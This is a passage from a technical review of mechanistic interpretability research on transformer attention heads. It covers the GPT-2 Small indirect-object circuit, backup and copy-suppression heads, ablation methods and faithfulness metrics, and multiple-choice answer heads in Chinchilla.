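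Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone. However, removing random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model scored the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

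### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the ablation, leaving out heads that already belonged to another class, and called these eight backup name movers.

Four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mostly to one or the other mention of the subject. Wang and colleagues say that their cutoff for including a head was arbitrary and that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit. The negative heads also contribute to the repair by opposing the right name less, although *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that their mechanism differs from that of the backup heads.

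The cause of this self-repair is unclear. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. Self-repair also occurs outside sentences about names. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, looking at the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Later components compensated for many of the heads in later layers, but usually only partly.

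A perfectly dormant backup looks exactly like a useless head as long as the name movers work. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that no score based only on a head's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish the two. Their method instead measures how much the effect of ablating a head grows after the name movers have gone:

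backup score = effect of ablating the head without the name movers − effect of ablating it with them

They tested this on the 141 heads other than the name movers. A randomly chosen backup from the list of eight outranked a randomly chosen head outside it 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance.

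Gong and colleagues also showed that the backups account for much of the model's resilience. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Adding the heads their method found to a circuit without backups roughly halved its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24.

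The backup heads contribute almost nothing when the model completes these sentences normally, so an account of that behavior can leave them out. The account has to include them if it should also predict what happens when someone ablates the name movers.

### What the 87% depends on

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test with different methods. They expressed the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the model's, so 100% means that the two agree. The changes they made seem minor, but they moved the score in the following ways:

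| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every position, not only outside the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more texts for mean ablation | Higher |
| Test only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA | Higher |
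| Average the percentages for individual prompts | Higher |

Depending on the method, scores could exceed 100%, which means that the circuit puts the right name further ahead of the wrong one than the model does. They could also fall below zero, which means that the circuit puts the wrong name ahead.

The first change, ablating connections instead of whole heads, is the most awkward for the original result. Ablating a head affects every component that reads its output, while ablating a connection affects only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections, such as the one from the S-inhibition heads to the queries of the name movers, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the specified positions, which matches the hypothesis best, the median score was well over 100%.

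The original paper's minimality tests start from a second value for the complete circuit, a logit difference of 2.62, which would be 74% of the model's performance instead of 87%.

The effect of the order of averaging is pure arithmetic. Suppose that the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1:

| | Model | Circuit | Circuit as a percentage of model |
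|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues calculated their score as the ratio of the means, which here is 2/2.25, or 89%. The mean of the ratios is 137.5%. The first method makes the circuit look slightly too weak, and the second makes it look much too strong. Neither measures the circuit's error on each prompt, which is 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The average error is 0.75, a third of the model's mean logit difference.

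The mean of the ratios is also very sensitive to prompts where the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's logit difference on a third prompt were 0.01 and the circuit's were 1, that prompt would score 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the prompts spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average partly because errors in opposite directions cancel, as they can in the loss-based scores for induction heads.

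### Matching the test to the claim

Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as it was described, rather than concluding that one method is right. If the description specifies connections and positions, the ablation should match both.

The choice of replacement value depends on what the circuit should explain. If it should include the mechanism that leads the model to predict a name next, they recommend zero ablation. If it should explain only which name the model predicts, mean ablation is suitable. They also recommend reporting a circuit's worst-case performance as well as its average.

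Another precaution is to repeat an experiment with a different type of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation for its main experiments, then repeated them with mean ablation. Changing the ablation can change the results drastically. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits using replacement values from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, two of its circuits for completing Python documentation had an accuracy of zero, while a circuit for the same task in another model still reached 0.92.

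Either mean or resample ablation can be the harder test. Resampling gave the name mover circuit lower scores, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments with other circuits, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation. The circuits found with activation patching were unsatisfying, so the paper used mean ablation, though it acknowledges that its circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing.

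### Choosing the replacement value by optimisation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson argue that the usual ablation methods mix two kinds of damage. Ablation deletes information the model needs, which is the effect researchers want to measure. But the replacement can also insert false information, or a combination of values that never occurred in training, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

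A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose that two heads contribute to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. The first always adds 1.5 and the second adds 2, for a total of 3.5. The second head outputs +1 when the first name in the sentence is right and −1 when the second name is right. Each is right half the time, so the head's mean output is 0, and mean ablation leaves a logit difference of 1.5 on every prompt. Resampling inserts the right signal on half the prompts, leaving a difference of 3.5, and the wrong signal on the other half, leaving −0.5. The average is still 1.5, but the model now chooses the wrong name half the time. Its average loss, considering only these two names, is 0.50, compared with 0.20 under mean ablation. Resampling deletes no more information than mean ablation, so the extra loss is all due to spoofing.

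Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with the component set to a, M)

L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average. The damage from a random replacement, as in resampling, is an average over its possible values, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best single value. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

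On the indirect object task, the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small were ablated one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance comes from the choice of what replaces its output.

Optimal ablation also makes the manual 26-head circuit look better. With other ablation methods, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections and 84% to 85% less divergence from the model's output. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, because the manual circuit was carefully analyzed and probably contains the important parts. But their argument depends on the circuit being good, so the same result cannot also be independent evidence for the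 circuit.

There is also a question of what the constant itself contributes. It contains no information about the particular prompt, but it can contain information about the task, such as that the next word should be a name. Optimal ablation therefore gives the circuit the same kind of help as mean ablation, and possibly more. (Patching only one direction within a component carries another risk, the subspace patching illusion, in which the patch activates a pathway that the model does not normally use.)

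### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

GPT-2 Small is right on more than 99% of these prompts, so its mistakes hardly affect an average. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often the circuit chooses the same name as the model separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Their faithfulness score also differs slightly from the original, because it subtracts what remains when they ablate every component.

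| Ablation method | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 64% | 91% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 91% | about 100% | 10.0% |

There are only two names to choose from, so whenever the circuit fails to reproduce one of the model's mistakes, it gives the right answer. Under mean ablation, this happens for about 85% of the mistakes. The circuit is therefore a good account of how to do the task, but it explains GPT-2 Small's failures poorly. Under resampling, it reproduces more of the mistakes but also changes 9% of the model's right answers to wrong ones, so part of the improvement may come from general disruption.

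Mistakes tend to occur when the model only slightly prefers one answer, and small errors in the circuit could easily reverse such choices. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with right answers for which the model's preference was equally slight. The gap between the two remained for every circuit they tested on this task.

They then searched for omitted heads that would make the circuit reproduce more of the model's mistakes. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of mistakes reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The gain and loss are closer in absolute numbers because the model made just 225 mistakes on 26,000 prompts. The larger circuit reproduced about 137 more mistakes but disagreed with the model on about 106 more of the prompts the model had answered correctly.

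Some of the restored heads affect the name movers. In one case, they changed the keys so that a name mover retrieved "Katie" less strongly and a negative head suppressed that name more. The circuit then predicted "Vanessa", as the model had. The original description of the name movers can be correct about what they copy but omit influences on where they attend.

### One circuit or several

The original analysis gives a single circuit for all 15 templates and both orders of names. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. They start from the components that directly affect the answer and work backwards. For a head that attends from one token to another, their method does the following:

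1. It splits the residual vector at each of the two tokens into the outputs of the earlier components.
2. It uses SVD to split the head's W_QK into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key.
3. It ranks every combination of component and direction by its effect on the attention weight.
4. It removes the highest-ranked combinations until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed combinations are the signals that caused the head to attend there. The method then repeats this for the heads that sent those signals. Circuits in GPT-2 Small had an average of 85 nodes and 154 connections.

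The circuits in GPT-2 Small formed two clear groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts. The circuits in Pythia-160M formed more groups, which were small and followed the wording of the templates. The comparison includes signals as well as components, so two circuits can differ even when they contain the same heads.

Name mover 9.9, for example, appears in both groups in GPT-2 Small but receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at "to", and 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt, the correct name comes first, so this signal would direct 9.9 to the wrong name, and 9.9 relies instead on more general signals about parallel structure.

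This is compatible with the earlier finding that position matters more than the identity of the repeated name, but it changes the account of how the position signal works. In BABA prompts, the signal seems to increase the name mover's attention to the right name, whereas the term "S-inhibition" suggests only that it reduces attention to the wrong one. The signal descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small passed a test of whether their description fitted better than chance. Franco and colleagues also chose their threshold by a rule of thumb and did not trace what causes an MLP to send a signal.

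*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether circuits found on prompts with one name order, ABBA or BABA, also work on the other. In one comparison, the ABBA circuit scored 0.87 on ABBA prompts but only 0.54 on BABA prompts, while the BABA circuit scored about the same on both (0.94 and 0.93). In another comparison, the ABBA circuit's score dropped less, from 0.96 to 0.86. A circuit can therefore depend on the prompts used to find it, even if a more general one exists.

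### The same criteria in a larger model

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) applied the three criteria to Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. The model had to classify a sentence after seeing examples with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". In their account, about 90 reader heads attend to the labels of examples from the same class as the new sentence and copy them. Other heads, which they call brakes, work against the most recent label.

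To test faithfulness, the researchers kept 67 named heads and the late MLPs and replaced the output of every other head at the final position. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At first, they replaced each output with that head's average on ordinary text. With rare words as labels, the margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79, but it fell about as far when they kept a random set of heads (−0.83) or no heads at all (−0.82). The averages from ordinary text were 2.5 times as far from the heads' actual outputs as averages from the task were. Replacing the outputs of about a thousand heads with these values disrupted the model so badly that the test could no longer distinguish a good circuit from a bad one.

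Taking replacement values from the task itself made the test informative, but it also introduced an error. Gao and Gao had taken each replacement from the next prompt in the dataset, which contained every prompt twice in a row with different pairs of labels. The replacement therefore came from the same sentences in the same order, which gave away information about the answer. A circuit of 79 heads seemed to do better than the whole model by 0.49 before they corrected this error, and did worse by 0.28 afterward.

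The corrected results, using resampling, are as follows. The margins for the circuits come from adding the reported changes to the intact values.

| Heads kept at the final position | Margin, rare words as labels | Margin, symbols such as "foo" as labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about the same size | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |
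| 189 named heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |

The 79 heads do much better than a random set and keep about half of the margin or slightly more. The circuit of 189 heads more than doubles the margin. Gao and Gao consider this circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, and explain that the omitted late heads mostly reduce the margin. But a circuit that leaves out these heads and performs far better than the model does not describe it closely. The test also covers only the final position. The model processes the rest of the prompt as usual, so the circuit receives the examples with their classes and labels already in place.

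No single head was necessary. Ablating any one head lowered the margin by at most 0.14, and ablating any one reader head lowered it by at most 0.09. Ablating 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74, while ablating 20 random heads had almost no effect. Gao and Gao did not run the weaker minimality test used for the name movers, in which a head can count as necessary once other heads have been removed.

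They attribute the large number of heads partly to limited output. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven. To test whether a few amplified readers could replace the others, they ablated 17 of the 20 readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 with rare words as labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four still left the margin 0.46 below normal, and multiplying by eight made it worse. The other readers must therefore supply information that these three lack.

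## A head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses copying

The two negative heads in the indirect object circuit, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the model's confidence in the correct name, which looks like a defect when only those sentences are studied. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, and described one main function that the head performs across all kinds of text. They call any head that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens a "negative head".

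Their account of L10H7 has three steps. For the text "All's fair in love and", they are:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, in this case "love".
2. At "and", L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love".

The model then predicts "war", but without L10H7 it predicts "love" again. Similarly, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the logit of "Adobe", which makes the right continuation, "passwords", more likely.

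To see how common this is, McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of tokens where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the loss. They counted a case as copy suppression if the same token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. About 80% of the cases they sampled met all three conditions. They read the model's predictions partway through with the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream by W_U as if no layers remained.

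### Evidence from the weights

A copy-suppressing head should have strongly negative entries on the diagonal of its expanded OV table, where a copying head has positive ones. McDougall and colleagues found that for 84.70% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. For 98.86%, the diagonal entry is in the lowest 5% of its column. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "that".

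They built this table from the output of the first MLP instead of the token embeddings:

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. If the model had no layers, this would make its table of next-token scores symmetric, so "Obama" after "Barack" would get the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". The first MLP can break this symmetry by giving each token a new representation for later layers. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the model's loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers therefore seem to identify tokens from the MLP's output.

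On the QK side, the account predicts that the head attends most to whichever token the model is about to predict. The corresponding table is

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

with a row for each predicted token and a column for each token the head could attend to. In 95.72% of rows, the diagonal entry is the largest.

A head that attends to earlier copies of the current token could also produce a large diagonal. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the vector for "the model predicts 'love'" is also the embedding of "love" as the current token. McDougall and colleagues therefore built a second table with the first MLP's output on both sides, as a baseline for this kind of "same-matching". The diagonal entries ranked much lower there. In related comparisons with embeddings on the query side, the median rank was between 64th and 79th, compared with first for predicted tokens. L3H0,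 a head that does attend to duplicates of the current token, showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of second for embeddings and about 1,900th for predicted tokens.

The OV result also holds fairly well on real text. When L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. In 42% of cases, the attended token was in the top ten but not first, and in 90% of these the most suppressed token differed from it only in something like capitalisation, number or verb form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may be a better description.

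### Deleting everything except copy suppression

The main test removes whatever is not part of the account and measures how much the model's predictions change. At each position, L10H7's output is a sum of result vectors, one for each source token it attends to. Copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) changes this sum in two ways.

**The OV part** restricts what the head can write. It projects each result vector r onto u, the unembedding vector of its source token, and keeps the projection only if it is negative:

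r → min(0, r·u / |u|²) u

Attending to "love" can then lower the logit of "love" and, to some extent, the logits of tokens with similar unembedding vectors, but the rest of the result vector is removed.

**The QK part** keeps the result vectors of only the 5% of source tokens that are most likely to come next according to the logit lens, and mean-ablates the others. In the example, it keeps "love" because the model is already predicting that word.

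The score compares the resulting damage with the damage from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

The score works like loss recovered, except that each D is an average KL divergence from the original model's predictions. On OpenWebText, McDougall and colleagues obtained these results:

| Part of the ablation applied | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| OV part alone | 81.1% |
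| QK part alone | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |
| Both, in the 1% of cases where mean ablation does most damage | 88.1% |

Most of the unexplained effect comes from the OV part. The OV part alone loses 18.9% and the QK part alone loses 4.8%. Their sum, 23.7%, is close to the 23.1% lost when both are combined. The account works best where the head matters most, so its average performance is not only due to cases where the head does little.

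### How much 76.9% explains

The 76.9% figure means that keeping only copy suppression, as the ablation defines it, leaves 23.1% of the average divergence that removing L10H7's direct effect would cause. It does not mean that the head suppresses copying 76.9% of the time, or that the description could replace 76.9% of the head's computation.

The remaining 23.1% of the KL divergence corresponds to a typical error in the logits about 48% as large as the effect of removing the head. This is because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in logits when that change is small, and the square root of 0.231 is about 0.48.

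Scores based on loss give similar results. CSPA recovers 82% of the head's effect as measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% as measured by the average absolute change at each token. The first measure lets errors in opposite directions cancel, which can often happen because L10H7 worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them. The absolute measure rises to 73.3% in the 1% of cases with the largest changes in loss.

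KL divergence can also miss errors when the model gives the correct token a very low probability. Changing that probability may affect the loss a lot but barely affect the KL divergence. CSPA tends to discard such effects because it keeps only tokens the model already considers likely.

McDougall and colleagues claim that "at least" 76.9% of L10H7's role is copy suppression. This could be an underestimate, since the OV part keeps only one direction and may discard some suppression of related words. But the test is also quite permissive, because many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50%, though L10H7 scored highest. Part of any head's score may come from general features of late heads, such as writing in the direction of the tokens they attend to. L10H7's 76.9% is therefore less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored near zero.

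The score covers only the head's direct effect on the logits and leaves out its indirect effects through later components, which matter fairly little for the loss. Ablating the direct path raised the loss by 0.0102, while ablating the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. An increase of 0.0102 is only about a 1% rise in perplexity, so L10H7 makes a modest contribution to the model's overall performance.

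### What the head responds to

The QK part of CSPA selects which source tokens to keep using the model's own predictions, but it leaves the head's real attention weights in place. It therefore shows that the tokens that matter for the head's output are usually ones the model is predicting, but not that the head uses those predictions to find them. It also doesn't explain how strongly the head attends to each token.

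A stricter test recalculates the attention scores. For each source token, it restricts the query's input to the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding vector. If L10H7 worked as the QK table suggests, this input should be enough to reproduce the head's effect. McDougall and colleagues found that it explained only 25% of the effect, even though they left the OV circuit unchanged.

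They then made the replacement more flexible by letting the query use the unembedding vectors of related words and by fitting a scaling factor and a constant for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, this adds about 100,000 fitted numbers. The score rose to 61%.

| How the test treats attention (OV circuit unchanged) | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Keeps the real weights, but only for the top 5% of predicted source tokens | 95.2% |
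| Recalculates the weights from each token's unembedding direction | 25% |
| Also uses related words and fitted numbers for each token | 61% |

The drop from 95.2% to 25% shows that the filter tests little of the attention mechanism. This mechanism is also hard to see in the weights. The 95.72% result describes a query that contains only one unembedding vector, whereas the real residual stream contains much more. On the indirect object task, the component of the name movers' output orthogonal to the correct name's unembedding vector contributed slightly more to L10H7's attention than the component along it.

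The key side is incomplete as well. In the cases where the head was most useful, McDougall and colleagues took the two tokens it attended to most and kept only the part of each token's key input that lay along its representation after the early layers. The median change in attention was −0.09, a large drop given that average attention was 0.21. The change shrank to −0.06 when they instead used a representation built up through all the earlier layers but without information from other words.

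These failures do not necessarily mean that the head has another function. In 57 of 6,000 cases, the flexible replacement still produced a KL divergence of at least 0.1. In 39 of these, the head attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests that the replacement was missing instances of copy suppression, perhaps involving names. The unembedding direction also tended to matter in the same cases as the rest of the query input. If the head had an unrelated function, one would expect cases where only the rest of the input mattered.

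In a post about the project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing say its main limitation is that they only partly understand the query input. As a result, they can predict fairly well what L10H7 will do once they know its attention pattern, but not when it will suppress a predicted token or by how much. They had long believed that the unembedding vector was the main input, as their earlier experiments seemed to show, until the direct intervention changed their minds.

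### Suppression and self-repair

Copy suppression explains why the negative heads contribute to self-repair in the indirect object task. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of the correct name, so the negative heads suppress it less.

McDougall and colleagues measured the direct contribution of every later component to the logit difference before and after ablating the name movers. If a component's contribution changes from x to y, its share of the self-repair is

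(y − x) / Σ(y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over all the later components. Suppose that a negative head's contribution changes from −1.5 to −0.6. It still favours the wrong name, but it has added 0.9 to the logit difference. If all the later components together added 2.3, its share would be 39%.

In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10 have a combined share of 39%. To check the cause, McDougall and colleagues replaced the input these heads receive from the name movers with input from prompts about other names. The heads then no longer attended clearly more to the right name, and the difference between their attention to the two names fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

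Most of the remaining self-repair comes from the backup heads, whose response hardly depends on the unembedding direction.

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. When L10H7 lowers a token's logit, L11H10 suppresses that token less, and ablating L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress it more. This interaction may account for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss.

The late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues studied compensate in a similar way. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* traced this kind of self-repair to individual neurons in Pythia-160M. When an attention head just before the last MLP layer was ablated, the neuron that compensated most had often been lowering the predicted token's logit and now lowered it less.

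### Suppression in other models and during training

Olsson and colleagues had found anti-induction heads, which attend to the same tokens as induction heads but lower their logits. Copy suppression can explain this behavior without any special mechanism for repeated sequences. An induction head predicts the next token of the sequence, and the negative head suppresses that prediction. *Copy Suppression* reports a strong correlation between anti-induction and suppression of the correct name in the indirect object task, among heads that lower the relevant logit in both tasks. L10H7 ranks highest on both in GPT-2 Small.

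The same paper also found copy-suppressing heads in Pythia models and in Llama-2 7B and 13B. The effects in the Llama models were much weaker, perhaps because copy suppression is spread across more heads in models that have more of them. On the indirect object task, these models had no clear division between heads that promote the right name and heads that oppose it.

It is less clear why training produces such heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they might prevent overconfidence. Most attention heads make GPT-2 Small more confident, but L10H7 makes it less confident, and removing its direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident overall. Alternatively, early heads may learn to copy too readily and later ones may learn to correct them. Using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding could also encourage the model to repeat the current token, but this cannot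 be the whole explanation, because Pythia uses separate matrices and still has negative heads.

Training records give some support to the idea that suppression corrects for copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed three Pythia models as they learned the indirect object task. Early in training, all three preferred the wrong name, the one that occurs twice. At its worst point, Pythia 160M put the right name ahead of the wrong one in only 31.7% of prompts. Heads that copied the repeated name were already active, but L8H9, the head that later suppressed that name most, put less than 1% of its attention on the name's second occurrence. A thousand training steps later, that share had risen to 85%.

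Dahiya and Blondin then copied the weights of the fully trained L8H9 into the early model. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same experiment closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

L8H9 helps with this task by suppressing the wrong name, while L10H7 in GPT-2 Small suppresses the right one. They may still work the same way if both respond to whichever name the model is predicting, but L8H9 could instead respond to the repetition itself. Copying develops first, which fits the correction theory, though Dahiya and Blondin do not establish why it does.

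Not every copy-suppressing head corrects an earlier head. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found suppression in small models where the copying and suppressing heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot receive the copying head's output or respond to its prediction. The suppressing head seems to make small adjustments to the result instead.

### Suppressing false statements or copying in general

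L10H7 and L11H10 also affect whether GPT-2 Small repeats a false statement. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple", and it favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Among the heads that favoured the true answer over the false one, L10H7 supplied 33% of the total direct contribution and L11H10 supplied 37%. Both attended to the false answer and lowered its logit.

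Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. Copy suppression predicts this result, since "Google" is both in the text and the model's likely next token. The result therefore doesn't show that the heads suppress statements the model knows to be false.

A reproducibility study by Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested the two explanations against each other. First, they repeated the original experiment with a wider range of multipliers:

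| Attention to the false answer multiplied by | True answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

With a multiplier of 100, the intervention disrupts the model so much that it usually gives neither answer. Multiplying the attention of random heads in the same layers by up to ten mostly left the model repeating the false statement, so the improvement depends on which heads are amplified.

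Campregher and colleagues then replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Heads that suppress only false statements should have little effect on these prompts, while heads that suppress copying should make the model less likely to output "Apple". The share of true answers fell steadily as the multiplier rose. In GPT-2 Small, it fell below 90% at a multiplier of five and below 70% at ten. In Pythia-6.9B, where they strengthened three other heads, it also fell below 70% at ten, and the model often output "the" or "also" instead.

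This supports general copy suppression, although it does not rule out some preference for suppressing false statements. Multiplying attention by ten exaggerates what a head does, and the heads might normally attend less to a true answer than to a false one. But if they had almost no attention on true answers, multiplying it by ten would have little effect.

Strengthening the heads also doesn't necessarily help GPT-2 Small recall facts. In 62.3% of its prompts, the subject of the sentence already contained the right answer, as "Apple Watch" does when the question is who makes it. When attention to the false answer was multiplied by ten, the model gave the right answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the right nor the false answer. Suppressing one copied word often just lets the model copy another. The intervention doesn't suppress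 the right answer in the subject because it increases attention only to the position of the false answer.

Many of the original prompts should also have been excluded. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that the model gets right when there is no false statement, but Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 Small met this condition, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. After correcting the selection, they still found that the same few heads mattered most in each model, mainly by promoting or suppressing the false answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was spread over more heads.

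"Suppresses copying in general" may be too broad a description for some heads. Campregher and colleagues found that the contributions of L10H7 and L11H10 varied with the type of answer, such as a place or a language, but favoured the true answer in every category they compared. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads had a strong effect in one category and almost none in another. One of them, L24H5, favoured the false answer in some categories and the true answer in others. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on that average would miss it.

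## Heads that pick the answer in multiple-choice questions

McDougall and colleagues described what L10H7 writes much more fully than where it attends. Two groups studying multiple-choice questions focused on where heads attend. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used only three directions to describe heads that attend to the letter of the right answer. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, used only one direction to describe heads that attend to the end of the chosen option.

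### Correct-letter heads in Chinchilla

Chinchilla is a 2022 language model from Google DeepMind. Its 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers with 64 heads each and is about 600 times the size of GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Each prompt lists four options, labeled (A) to (D), and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter.

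Matching an answer to its letter seems to be a separate skill from identifying the right answer. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance. It did slightly better, at 32%, when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead. The 70-billion-parameter model reached 68% on letters and 65% on text.

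In the large model, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supply 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter's logit relative to the other three letters' logits. Some of these heads, the correct-letter heads, attend from the final position to the right letter and raise its logit. One of them, L40H62, has the largest direct effect of any component. Other heads attend to one fixed letter or to all four equally, so they cannot find the right answer by themselves.

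### Four terms and three directions

Lieberum and colleagues recorded each correct-letter head's query at the final position and its keys at the four letters, on 1,024 prompts. They then split every query into the average query q̄ and a remainder δq, and every key into the average key k̄ and a remainder δk. The attention score for letter j becomes a sum of four terms (leaving out the usual scaling):

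q · k_j = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk_j + δq · δk_j

The first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they cannot affect which one the head picks. The third would matter if the head always used the same query and the key of whichever letter was right matched it. In the fourth, the query changes with the question, so that it matches the second letter's key when the second answer is right, for example. When the researchers measured the terms separately, only the fourth identified the right letter.

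They then applied SVD to the remainders and kept the three strongest directions, which hold 65% to 80% of the variance of the queries and keys, depending on the head. To test these directions, they computed a head's attention from the reduced queries and keys of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another prompt. The loss was the same as with the full queries and keys. When they also reduced the values to three directions, which hold 80% to 90% of the values' variance, the heads' direct effects were essentially unchanged.

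The approximation here discards 20% to 35% of the variance without measurable harm. As in the first section's diag(10, 1) example, the share of variance kept is a poor guide to how good the approximation is.

The limit of three dimensions follows from having four answer options. Each prompt contains every letter once, so after subtracting the average key, the mean keys for A, B, C and D sum to zero and therefore span at most three dimensions. With eight options, the limit would be seven. The more informative result is that the head still works without anything outside those dimensions.

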